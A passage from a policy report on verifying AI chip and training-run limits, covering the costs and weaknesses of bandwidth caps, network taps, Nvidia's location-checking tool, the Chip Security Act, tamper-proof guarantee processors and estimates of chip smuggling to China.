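| Guards and shielding | Needed | Needed |

Reorganising an existing cluster would waste some of its network. The transceivers linking each 256-GPU unit to other units would cost about $230,000 at Cankaya's prices, or $180 million across the site. The operator could no longer use this equipment at full speed, and it costs far more than the limiters would. Disconnecting about 200,000 cables would take 17,000 hours, assuming five minutes each. A new site built only to answer users could leave out these links, saving many times the cost of its limiters.

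The groups also have to match the way companies run their models. Prefill servers pass large amounts of working data to decoding servers, so a bandwidth cap between them would slow the service badly. A group containing one of DeepSeek's prefill units and one of its decoding units would need 176 GPUs, more than the 128 in Scher and Thiergart's example or the 72 in Lucid's. Newer racks should make this easier because they fit more computing power and memory into one group.

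Lucid's design places further burdens on operators. Any web search or code execution that a model requests would have to run outside the pod, and the result would come back as a new request. Because routing is random, a follow-up question will usually reach a pod that has not stored the conversation and must process the whole text again. Lucid expects ordinary text services to need only modest re-engineering, but it expects much more disruption to debugging, fine-tuning and research. It has not measured how random routing affects speed.

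That effect could decide which method is cheaper. If the site lost 1% of its output, replacing the lost capacity would cost about $93 million. A loss of 0.3% to 0.5% would cancel the saving on devices in 72-GPU groups. Limits would still be cheaper overall if taps required reproducible software that slowed work by 5%, but that advantage would shrink if the slowdown were negligible.

### Would a cap block image services?

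Lucid set its cap at about twice the highest legitimate traffic it expected, 30 to 60 megabytes a second. That peak comes from users sending images to a model. The calculation for outgoing data covers text and numerical summaries of documents, but not generated images or videos.

Image generators could exceed Lucid's limit. Under the earlier estimates for image traffic, 72 H100s would produce between 1.04 Gb/s, slightly above the limit, and about 65 Gb/s. The faster chips in an NVL72 rack would probably produce more.

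Raising the cap to 65 Gb/s would cut Lucid's penalty from 370-fold to about sixfold. A verifier would do better to set a separate limit for image services and record their traffic. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also recommend setting limits for each service, because their image test came close to the 1-megabyte limit with only one request every two seconds. Their video test produced less traffic because each clip took so long to compute.

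### Would a cap stop newer training methods?

The main objection is that a cap works best against training a large new model from scratch, and less well against other kinds of training. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many attempts at a task, then undergoes a much smaller amount of conventional training on the attempts that scored well. Generating attempts is the same kind of work as answering users, so most of it would fit under a cap. Other methods change only a small share of a model's weights, which also reduces the data that chips must exchange.

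*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* argues that communication limits might barely slow reinforcement learning unless the verifier adds stronger checks, such as accurately re-running outputs. The essay predicts that engineers could install secure bandwidth limiters with a year's notice, so its objection is about how well they would work.

Low-communication training poses a similar problem. Scher and Thiergart's estimate of its traffic is 13 times the limit Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested against, but only about a tenth of Lucid's cap. Lucid therefore relies on each pod's small memory and random routing, as well as its bandwidth cap, to defend against these methods.

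Proponents reply that most current low-communication methods need a complete copy of the model, including the extra data used in training, at each location. A model ten times the current size would not fit in one of Lucid's pods. Lucid also notes that the largest public runs with these methods trained models of only about 10 billion parameters. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that the bursts they measured were easy to distinguish from answers to users, though they tested only a basic version of one method.

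This is a good reply for very large new models, as long as training methods do not improve much, but it doesn't answer the objection about reinforcement learning. Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave that question for future work and accept that limits "may not be effective" against such methods. Lucid excludes reinforcement learning within a single pod from its claims and proposes re-running outputs as a second phase. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that coarse measures, such as the share of computing spent on training, are not enough to rule out secret development.

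Installing limits first would make that second phase cheaper. With a 1 Gb/s cap on each 72-GPU group, all the groups at the site could together send out at most 2.8 Tb/s, whereas the links from a single 256-GPU unit can now carry 204.8 Tb/s. The verifier could then hash all traffic on the capped connections, possibly with the same devices that enforce the cap, and would not need splitters and optical switches on the fast links between units.

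## What do location tracking and monitoring built into chips cost?

Checking a chip's location costs very little because software on machines that customers already own can do it. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, estimates that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Nvidia already offers its own location-checking software for free. Chips that report what they are computing would cost more and take longer to introduce, and the most ambitious proposal has no published price per chip.

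Location checks can reveal that chips have left a declared data centre, which network taps cannot do because they record only what happens inside it.

### How signal delay reveals a location

The verifier places a trusted server, called a landmark, at a known location. The landmark sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key held in its hardware and sends it back. The signature identifies the chip, and the reply time limits how far away the chip can be, because light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond.

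Suppose a landmark in Singapore checks a chip that should be in Kuala Lumpur, about 310 kilometres away, and the reply arrives after 4 milliseconds:

4 milliseconds × 200 kilometres per millisecond ÷ 2 = 400 kilometres

The chip is therefore no more than 400 kilometres from Singapore. It cannot be in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 38 milliseconds. Indirect cable routes, busy networks and the time needed to sign the reply can only make a chip seem further away than it is. A cautious verifier would also allow for radio links, which carry signals at about 300 kilometres per millisecond. That would raise the limit to 600 kilometres, which still rules out Shanghai.

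A distant landmark is less useful. Hanoi and Haikou, a city on the Chinese island of Hainan, are both about 2,200 kilometres from Singapore, so reply times to a landmark in Singapore could not show which of the two cities a chip was in. If the landmark were in Hanoi, a reply within one millisecond would put the chip within 100 kilometres of the city, and the Chinese border is further away than that.

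The equipment cost therefore depends mainly on the number of landmarks. Fifty rented servers at an assumed $2,000 a year each would cost $100,000 a year, which fits within IAPS's estimate. The full $1 million spread over 100,000 chips would be $10 per chip, compared with $240 to $340 per H100-equivalent for a full set of network taps.

The method is accurate to about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, according to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports this estimate secondhand, from another news outlet. That accuracy is usually enough to tell which country a chip is in, but not which of two neighbouring data centres. The method also doesn't show who is using the chip, so a Chinese company could rent it remotely without changing the result.

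### What has Nvidia deployed?

Nvidia introduced its tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence, in 2025 and designed it partly to monitor the health of the hardware. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that customers install an open-source program on their servers, and that the program reads data about the chips without changing anything and sends it to an Nvidia cloud service. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that Nvidia's tracking software estimates location from network delays and data from the GPUs.

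On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neocloud" providers outside the United States to use the tool. These companies rent accelerators to other organisations, and could use it to prove the identity and location of their chips to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces export controls. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia had previously required the tool only of Southeast Asian providers that wanted official partner status.

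Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs, but nobody outside the company has checked that count. That is half the number of GPUs at the original Colossus 1, and about 0.5% of the 20 million frontier AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten counted worldwide. The new requirement should increase coverage, but Nvidia gave no start date and did not list which chips the requirement applies to, according to Voltgrid News. Nvidia has also not disclosed any penalties for refusing, according to TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities*.

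Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool is free (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*), but operators still have to install and maintain it. If a provider with 10,000 GPUs spent half the time of an engineer who costs $250,000 a year on that work, it would pay $12.50 per GPU each year. For many providers, staff time would probably cost more than the whole central system.

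Nvidia made the announcement just before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to Congress about chip smuggling. On 1 December, Huang acknowledged in a closed House session that some American AI chips had been diverted to China, according to a lawmaker quoted in WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026). Two days later, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled, with our chips in it." Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling* reports that he presented Fleet Intelligence as part of the remedy.

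The hearings also raised doubts about checks that rely on a company's own count. Huang had earlier said that Nvidia had "counted every one" of its GPUs at Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company under investigation for suspected diversion. Senator Elizabeth Warren replied at the hearing that some had reportedly turned up in China (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Huang maintains that the company did not divert the hardware.

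### What would the Chip Security Act require?

The Chip Security Act would turn location checks from a company policy into a legal requirement for advanced AI chips sent abroad. It was not yet law in early December 2026. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, cites unnamed sources who said that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill and that the last senator they needed had approved. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

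*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), a version of the Act offered in June, would let exporters use regular on-site audits, sworn statements from a reliable company that it still controls the chips, or signal-delay checks. The Commerce Department would have 210 days to assess the options and their costs, and a year to issue a final rule. If the Act became law at the end of December 2026, the rule would be due by the end of 2027. Eastland's sources say the Act changed little in the final negotiations, but the final text could still differ from the June version.

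Huizenga's version has several limits that affect cost. The department could not require physical changes to chips for location checks, or a "kill switch" to disable them. The rules would also not apply to chips inside the United States, so the Act would create a record of exported chips but leave out most of the chips that the largest American companies keep in the country.

### What does the official cost estimate cover?

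The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) puts the cost to the government at $12 million over 2026–2031. The office, which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, published this figure in May, based on the version that a House committee had approved in March. It assumes that BIS would need the equivalent of ten more full-time staff:

10 × $240,000 = $2.4 million a year

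The estimated cost is $12 million over five full years. The new staff would write regulations, process licence applications, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. The estimate doesn't include landmark servers or teams of inspectors.

The office also finds that the Act's mandates, meaning the new duties it places on private companies, would cost less than $214 million a year. American budget rules require the office to say whether a bill's mandates would cost more than a set threshold, which was $214 million in 2026. The finding does not cover the cost of tracking required as a condition of an export licence. A company that exports advanced chips already needs a licence and has no right to expect one, so the rules treat any condition attached to it as part of getting permission and not as a mandate.

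The finding covers only companies that do not need a licence but help to make, sell or transfer the chips. They would have to answer requests for information, and the office expects them to have that information readily available.

| Cost | Treatment in the official estimate |
|---|---|
| Extra BIS staff | $12 million over 2026–2031 |
| Information requests to companies that need no licence | Below $214 million a year |
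| Tracking or audits required of licence holders | Not counted as a mandate, so not priced |
| Sales lost to foreign competitors | Not priced |

So the $214 million is neither an estimate of what tracking would cost nor an upper limit on it. A Reuters report in The Standard says the Act could create new compliance costs for Nvidia but gives no figure.

The cost would depend heavily on which checks the department chose. If an annual on-site audit costs $20,000, it would cost $2 per chip a year at a site with 10,000 chips, but $200 per chip at a site with 100. Signal-delay checks would be much cheaper for the small site, because adding another chip costs the verifier almost nothing.

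In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar (2026) recommends starting with signal-delay checks and following up suspicious results with a video inspection or a visit. Video is cheaper than a visit, but a smuggler could stage it or fake it with AI. Delay checks reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, because the chips are not connected to a network. Smugglers can divert chips at that stage, before anyone installs them.

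Avellar also finds that BIS struggles to carry out its existing checks, and that the $450 million requested for 2027 would not fully solve the problem. The ten extra staff would add about 0.5% to that budget. Avellar therefore favours having exporters or accredited private auditors do much of the work, which would move most of the cost from the government to companies.

### Objections to location tracking

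*Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a Townhall opinion piece by a former congressman, reports that the Semiconductor Industry Association has called the mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia has decided to require Fleet Intelligence, which makes "infeasible" hard to defend. "Untested" is a fairer criticism, since nobody has published an independent test of how well the tool detects smuggling.

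A well-resourced smuggler might also fool the location check. If someone extracted the secret key from a chip, a computer near the landmark could answer in its place while the chip worked in China. Better protection for the key makes this harder, but a software update cannot strengthen the hardware that holds it. Avellar replies that a check can be worthwhile even if some people evade it, because it makes smuggling more expensive.

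A recent criminal case supports that reply. American prosecutors have accused people associated with the server maker Super Micro of helping to divert about $2.5 billion of Nvidia-powered servers to China. According to Tom's Hardware, the alleged scheme used empty server cases to satisfy inspectors before the real machines were shipped onward. An empty case has no chip to sign a response, so a digital check would have forced the alleged smugglers to attack the chips' keys as well.

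Tracking could also create security risks. Software on every server gives hackers another way in, and a central record of where the world's AI chips are would be valuable to a thief or a hostile state. Fleet Intelligence only reads data, and outsiders can inspect its code, which reduces the risk from hackers using the software but does little to protect a central record. Huizenga's version would rule out checks that meaningfully weaken a chip's cybersecurity, and would require the department to study new vulnerabilities when it considers stronger checks.

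Lawful companies worry about delays. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American company that sells Nvidia systems in Malaysia, told Martin that new US licensing rules for several countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, were "another hurdle" for customers who had already passed background checks. He said the company would gladly use Fleet Intelligence if it helped customers get approval. IAPS similarly argues that tracking could reduce the need for broad bans and licence requirements on whole countries.

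Lost sales could cost far more than the technology. At the earlier figure of about $31,000 of computing hardware per GPU, one cancelled order for 10,000 GPUs would cost American suppliers up to $310 million, more than 300 times IAPS's estimate for the entire system. The Townhall article warns that buyers might switch to Chinese suppliers, citing Huawei's shipments of 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. But American export controls already restrict competition in China, so those sales are weak evidence of whether tracking would drive away buyers elsewhere.

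Chinese suspicion is harder to overcome. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in its H20 chips. Nvidia has denied the allegation, and *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs* (Morales, 2026) quotes its earlier statement, "We don't install secret tracking devices in our products." Open-source software that customers install themselves is not secret, but it still reports to an American company, for checks by an American agency. This arrangement can work for export controls because foreign buyers can accept it or buy elsewhere. Under a treaty, China would probably want a system that an American company could not control, and the United States would want the same assurance about Chinese chips.

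### Can existing chips report what they are doing?

Many recent chips can already sign statements about themselves, a process called attestation. When the chip starts up, it computes a hash of its basic software and settings. A verifier can then send the chip a random number, and the chip signs the number and the hash together. The random number proves that the answer is new, the signature shows which chip sent it, and the hash shows whether anyone has changed the software.

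That can confirm that a genuine chip is running approved basic software, but not which model the chip is training. To report how it is used, the chip would need additional approved software that recorded, for example, hashes of the model weights in its memory, as Shavit proposed in 2023. A verifier would then have to compare those records with the declared work.

Fleet Intelligence supports attestation only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, according to TecnoAndroid, but it can also collect data from the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100. Given Blackwell's share of the world's computing power, attestation could cover roughly half of the total without new hardware if all the owners opted in.

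No published estimate gives the cost of adding secure usage reports to chips, but rough figures suggest that even a 0.1% slowdown would cost more than developing the software. Twenty engineers working for two years at $250,000 a year each would cost $10 million, or $10 per chip if spread over a million chips. If the software slowed the chips by 0.1%, replacing the lost capacity would cost $31 per GPU. A 1% slowdown would cost $310, about as much as a full set of taps.

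Reports from existing chips share a weakness with location checks. Both depend on keys and software that one manufacturer designed. Adding a separate processor that others can inspect would reduce that dependence.

### What would a built-in guarantee processor cost?

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes to combine such a processor with a tamper-proof enclosure. The design, known as flexHEG, would work in four steps:

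1. The "guarantee processor" sits next to the accelerator. In the strongest version, data passes through it on the way in and out.
2. The parties load an agreed set of rules, which they can update later.
3. The processor checks the accelerator's work against the rules. It can keep a signed record or block work that breaks them.
4. The enclosure detects attempts to open it and makes the device unusable or erases its keys.

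A guarantee processor could monitor data that optical taps cannot reach, such as traffic on the copper cables inside a rack, where the cost of tapping is still unknown. It could also check work as it happens, without storing huge amounts of traffic for later.

The proposal covers options from software changes to custom hardware and suggests engineers could develop such systems by 2027. Manufacturers would then have to add them to chips or servers and produce them in large numbers.

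There is no published unit cost, but the hardware can be compared with taps, which cost $240 to $340 per GPU, or about $1,900 to $2,700 for an eight-GPU server. To be cheaper, the processor and enclosure together would have to cost less than that. Even one of Cankaya's $5,000 FPGAs per server would cost more than the taps, and eight would add $40,000, or 16%, to a server with $248,000 of computing hardware.

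As with taps, a custom chip would be cheaper only if made in large numbers. Assuming the design costs $100 million, it would add $1,000 to the cost of each device if the manufacturer made 100,000, but only $20 if it made five million. A custom chip would therefore make economic sense only if a large manufacturer or several governments adopted it.

Repairs could cost more than the devices. At the failure rate Meta reported, a site with 200,000 GPUs would have about 35,000 unexpected failures a year. Suppose 1% of them required someone to open an enclosure, and the operator then had to scrap the whole server:

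350 servers × $248,000 ≈ $87 million a year

That is almost 1% of the site's $9.3 billion cost, every year. A workable design would need a secure way for technicians to open and reseal enclosures, probably with people from both sides present.

American law might also restrict what the processor could do. Huizenga's version of the Chip Security Act would not direct the department to require anything that hinders a chip's function. A flexHEG device that kept records might be acceptable, but one that blocked forbidden work would probably need separate legislation or an international agreement. That version would also give the department two years to first assess stronger checks and two more to require any, so a law passed at the end of 2026 might not lead to a requirement until the end of 2030.

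### How long would new chips take to replace the old ones?

Even after manufacturers start selling chips with new monitoring functions, the older ones stay in use. If the total stock grows by a factor *g* each year and every new chip has the function, the share of the stock that has it after *t* years is:

share = 1 − 1 ÷ *g*^*t*

The table uses the recent growth rate, the rate implied by AI 2027's forecast for the number of chips, and a rate in between. It counts from the first sale of the new chips and assumes nobody retires the old ones.

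| Annual growth | Half of the stock | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6-fold (recent growth in computing power) | 9 months | 2.4 years | 4.8 years |
| 2-fold | 1 year | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 1.65-fold (forecast growth in the number of chips) | 1.4 years | 4.6 years | 9.2 years |

Waiting for new chips with the function built in, instead of retrofitting existing ones, would let the stock without it keep growing while engineers designed and manufactured the new chips. If that took two years and the stock kept growing at the recent rate of 2.6-fold a year, the stock without the function would be almost seven times as large when the new chips went on sale. At that rate, the new chips would then make up most of the stock within a year.

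Retiring most of the old chips would not remove the risk either. If the stock reached 100 million H100-equivalents before the new chips arrived, and owners later retired 99% of it, the remaining million would have as much computing power as five sites the size of the original Colossus 1. A large secret project would need only a small part of that.

Retrofitting can start sooner. Location software for existing chips costs a few dollars per chip, plus the operator's staff time, while network taps cost hundreds of dollars per chip. It might also be possible to fit tamper-proof enclosures to servers already in use. At four hours per server, a site with 200,000 GPUs in 25,000 servers would need 100,000 hours of work. On top of the price of the enclosures, labour would cost about $7.5 million at $150,000 per worker per year. The site would also lose 800,000 GPU-hours while the servers were switched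 off, worth $1.6 million to $3.2 million at a rental price of $2 to $4 per GPU-hour.

Tapping the million old chips in the example would cost $240 million to $340 million, so a government would not have to wait for owners to replace them, but it would have to know where they were. Location checks could therefore be worth introducing first, because a register of today's chips would show which ones still needed taps once most chips in use were newer models.

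## What could the monitoring verify, and what would it miss?

Monitoring could give strong evidence about which models a declared data centre runs and whether it is carrying out a very large training run. The evidence would be weaker for smaller runs, and network taps provide no information about undeclared chips. The table lists four possible rules and the methods that would help check compliance with each. The ratings apply only if the devices work as designed, which nobody has yet shown at full scale.

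| Rule | Monitoring that gives evidence | Strength at declared sites | What else the verifier needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training run above a set size | Compute-fabric samples, storage taps, bandwidth limits | Strong for the largest runs, weak for small ones | An account of how the chips spent their time; a search for hidden chips |
| Only approved models may run | Edge and storage taps, with re-running | Strong | A list of approved models and tests to decide what goes on it |
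| A limit on total computing power | Chip counts, location checks, electricity readings | Strong | Factory and sales records; a search for hidden chips |
| No chips in certain countries | Location checks | Strong for chips that answer, none for the rest | A register of chips, visits and intelligence work |

### A ban on training runs above a set size

Researchers usually measure a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for verifying or enforcing AI agreements. Four would ban runs above a limit, which is between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ operations depending on the proposal. In one, the limit is 10²⁵, the level above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

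The limit determines how much hardware a violator would need. An H100 can perform about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If a training run uses 40% of that speed, then:

10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹⁰ GPU-seconds ≈ 6.9 million GPU-hours

| Limit in operations | GPU-hours | H100s needed for a three-month run | H100s needed for a one-year run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 690,000 | 320 | 80 |
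| 10²⁵ | 6.9 million | 3,200 | 800 |
| 10²⁷ | 690 million | 320,000 | 80,000 |

Satellite detection becomes reliable at about 10,000 H100s. Breaking the highest limit within a year takes far more than that, while breaking the lowest in the same time takes about 80. Koopmanschap and Barten note that 100 H100s would fit in a 12-metre container with no distinctive cooling equipment outside.

At a declared site, samples from the compute fabric would contain the gradients of a secret run, and storage taps would record it saving copies of the model. Bandwidth limits would slow the run, but they work less well against low-communication training and reinforcement learning. Edge taps give the weakest evidence of a secret run because training can keep almost all its traffic inside the building.

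The verifier also has to rule out a run that fits into the gaps between declared jobs. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which the operator keeps a register of what its chips did, the verifier checks it, and the operator shows that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation. A site with 200,000 GPUs has about 1.75 billion GPU-hours a year. If the verifier could account for 95% of them, the remaining 88 million would be enough for 12 runs of 10²⁵ operations, but only an eighth of a run of 10²⁷. Ten such sites would have enough unexplained hours for one run of 10²⁷, but they would have to exchange data, and taps at the edges of the sites could record it.

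A high limit is therefore much easier to verify than a low one, but governments may have to lower it as better algorithms reduce the computing power a dangerous model needs. Baker and colleagues doubt that any regime could hold back a fixed level of capability indefinitely. They see verification as a way to understand the newest capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread.

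### A rule that only approved models may run

Taps suit this rule best, because re-running a sample of answers shows whether an approved model produced them. Storage taps add a second check by recording which models the servers load. According to Cankaya, storage taps can help reveal an undeclared model, but not extra, secret use of a declared one. Bandwidth limits and location checks add almost nothing, because an unapproved model can produce the same kind of traffic from the same place.

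Someone also has to decide which models to approve. Scher and Thiergart warn that the science of testing models is at an early stage, so many important properties may remain impossible to verify. Testing a rival's model also means handling its weights. Baker and colleagues report that the UK government's AI Security Institute has piloted confidential safety tests on secure hardware with the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. But the participants were cooperating, and Baker and colleagues expect that a capable attacker could break into current versions of this hardware.

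The rule is also easier to break on a small scale, because a finished model may run on a few servers. Baker and colleagues' scheme would not necessarily detect such a small deployment, though they think network taps or on-chip functions might.

### Rules on how many chips exist and where they are

To check a limit on total computing power, a verifier mainly has to count chips. Inspectors can do that at declared sites, and electricity readings provide a rough cross-check.

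Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would ban computing speeds above 10¹⁹ or 10²⁰ operations a second, equivalent to roughly 10,000 or 100,000 H100s. Another would monitor hardware above the equivalent of 16 H100s, or two ordinary servers. Inspectors could not search every building for two servers, so enforcing that rule would depend almost entirely on tracking chips from the factory.

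Limiting operations performed instead of chips owned would require a meter on each chip. The H100 already has counters that track its operations, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that engineers designed them for debugging and that firmware can access them, so they would be weak evidence against a determined cheat.

A prompt signed reply to a location check is good evidence that a chip is outside the countries where it is banned. A chip that does not reply might be broken, in a warehouse or in one of those countries. A regime would therefore need a register of every chip, a deadline for replies, and visits to owners whose chips miss it. Even then, it would not cover chips already smuggled into those countries, whose owners have no reason to enrol them.

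### Why do the readiness ratings disagree?

Three studies reach different conclusions about readiness, mainly because they address different questions. Baker and colleagues (2025) ask whether a method could withstand a determined state. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to a working product, from "currently deployable" through "near-term" and "requires R&D" to "speculative". Koopmanschap and Barten (July 2026) ask how small a facility can be before a method stops working.

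| Method | Baker and colleagues | *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* | Koopmanschap and Barten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring built into chips | Severe, unsolved security problems | Compute meters require R&D | Part of a regime they consider sufficient, with shutdown as a last resort |
| Recognising training from power and network readings | Too coarse to meet any of the four verification goals in full | Deployable with cooperative operators; near-term against cheats | One of several checks that could make shutdown unnecessary |
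| Finding hidden sites from outside | A supplement to tracking chips and questioning staff | Electricity monitoring deployable for coarse detection | Mostly works above 10,000 H100-equivalents, then degrades sharply |

The studies disagree most about declared data centres. Baker and colleagues expect that, until research advances, cheaters could get around both chip-based functions and external devices. According to the April taxonomy, the tools a treaty most needs are also the least mature. Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic because their regime lets the authorities cut the power as a last resort if the checks leave doubt. Cutting the power would stop a violation, but it would not verify permitted work, and an operator whose site earns $78 million a day would resist an agreement that relied on it.

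Lead times also depend on whether they include deployment. The taxonomy cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that the new chips would then take four years to spread widely, for a total of five and a half to eight years. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version of a flexHEG guarantee processor in under two years and then retrofit it. Their estimate excludes installation time, but retrofitting avoids the wait for owners to replace their chips.

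A method that is ready to install may still miss operators who cheat. Software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work. A utility can detect a steady 10-megawatt load, but such loads are common, so the load alone doesn't show that a site is training AI. Koopmanschap and Barten cite 137 American cryptocurrency mining sites, some drawing up to 500 megawatts, and many factories and hospitals also use power around the clock.

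### How many chips could be outside the system?

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's stock, a third of China's, and more than three times the size of the original Colossus 1.

Epoch AI combined two estimates of chip smuggling. The first starts with the chips that indictments and news reports describe as diverted or missing, which total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then allows for false or exaggerated claims and adds an estimate of undetected smuggling, which brings the total to about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by their likely sales and adds chips that buyers import directly, which gives about 700,000.

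Neither calculation is precise. Epoch AI assumes that investigators have found between 10% and 80% of diverted chips, and the low end of that range implies eight times as much smuggling as the high end. About 90% of the documented total comes from the Super Micro and Megaspeed cases, and the allegations in both remain unproven. An earlier estimate of 452,000, by an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, is well within Epoch AI's range, but the two estimates are not independent because both draw on the same 2024 study of the grey market.

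Smuggling chips into China breaks American export rules, but selling them there is legal, so their owners could declare them if a treaty gave them a reason to. The estimate is therefore better evidence of how hard it is for outsiders to track chips than of how many China would hide under a treaty. If China declared 1.3 million H100-equivalents and a verifier could not tell whether it had another 660,000, a limit on its total computing power would be hard to enforce.

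Koopmanschap and Barten use chip ownership data to estimate how large a hidden cluster could be. In Epoch AI's data, 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips were linked to a company, and another 1.12 million were attributed to China without named owners. The remaining 3.36 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further research to trace many of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for, which is a rough upper limit on the size of any hidden cluster. A cluster that large would be hard to conceal, but they cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

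The evidence for satellite detection is also limited. It comes from one study, whose software recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed the four smaller ones.

People may be a better source of evidence than satellites. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and interviews the quickest methods to introduce, partly because frontier AI involves so many staff. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. A small hidden site would need far fewer people, though, and a state could choose loyal ones and watch them closely. The number of potential witnesses could fall further as AI systems take over more of the engineering.

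### Work that stays inside a copper-linked rack

Optical taps cannot capture data that accelerators exchange over copper inside a rack. How much this matters depends on the size of the training runs the rule covers. If each of the 72 chips in an NVL72 rack had the computing power of 2.5 H100s, the rack would take about five months to complete a training run of 10²⁴ operations, more than four years for 10²⁵ and about 440 years for 10²⁷.

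Cankaya expects the much larger NVL576 to be able to train a frontier model, but a large run on it might take too long. A run of 10²⁵ operations needs the computing power of about 1,600 H100s to finish in six months, and a run of 10²⁷ needs about 160,000. The blind spot is therefore most serious for low training limits, changes to an existing model and secret use of a finished one.

A secret job's instructions and results would still have to pass the edge taps. Cankaya considers a site with 100,000 GPUs that produces about 100 million tokens a second. Secretly sending out 0.1% of that output would take 1.6 to 3.2 megabits a second. Cankaya guesses that strict rules on message formats could limit hidden signals through the edge taps to around 100 bits a second, which is at least 16,000 times too slow to send that much. The guess is not based on measurements of real edge traffic, and the protection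 would be much weaker if hidden signals could carry megabits a second.

### Traffic that even the operator cannot decrypt

Confidential computing is a hardware feature that keeps data encrypted so that even the owner of a server cannot read it. The chips create the encryption keys and never release them. A tap can still hash the encrypted traffic, but the hash is no longer useful evidence, because re-running the model reproduces the unencrypted answer and nobody can encrypt it in the same way without the key to compare the hashes.

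This is still uncommon inside AI clusters. Nvidia's Hopper chips slow down when they encrypt data transfers, and Cankaya expects efficient encryption across whole clusters to arrive with the Rubin generation at the earliest. Cankaya describes three possible responses:

- The agreement could require operators to leave the tapped links unencrypted. Customers would then lose some protection against a dishonest operator, although the taps might reveal an operator sending their data out of the building.
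- The secure hardware could check compliance itself. Both states would then have to trust the company that made it.
- Active taps could decrypt the traffic and encrypt it again. This would be more complex and would probably slow the network.

Confidential computing could let a chip report on its own work without revealing secrets, but it could also make network taps useless. Governments would therefore have to decide which network links may use it before operators install it widely.

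### Why might a high chance of detection be enough?

Most proposals assume that a cheating state wants to remain in the agreement, so it gains only if nobody finds out. If *G* is the gain from cheating undetected and *L* is the loss from being caught, cheating does not pay when:

probability of detection > *G* ÷ (*G* + *L*)

If the loss from being caught is four times the gain from cheating undetected, a 20% chance of detection is enough to deter a state that weighs expected loss against expected gain. If the loss is only a quarter of the gain, the chance has to exceed 80%. The penalty therefore matters as much as the technology. Baker and colleagues list sanctions, export controls and the withdrawal of security guarantees among the possible penalties.

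Repeated checks also help. If each month's checks had a 20% chance of exposing a secret project, the chance of exposing it within a year would be:

1 − 0.8¹² ≈ 93%

This assumes that the monthly chances of detection are independent, but a method of cheating that works in January will probably work in February too. Collecting different kinds of evidence is therefore more valuable than repeating the same check. A prover that found a flaw in the taps could still be exposed by inspectors, sensors or its own staff.

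Deterrence fails if a state is willing to leave the agreement. Such a state may not mind being caught after its project is finished, so the verifier has to detect a violation early enough for other states to respond. If the verifier audits records twice a year, a three-month training run could start and finish between audits.

After detecting a possible violation, investigators also have to establish whether one occurred and who was responsible. Even if they rule out a technical fault, a cloud customer may have committed the violation without the involvement of the cloud company or its government. Baker and colleagues suggest responses that escalate from a request for an explanation to a focused investigation, more intrusive monitoring, a temporary shutdown and partial penalties.

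### The dispute over feasibility

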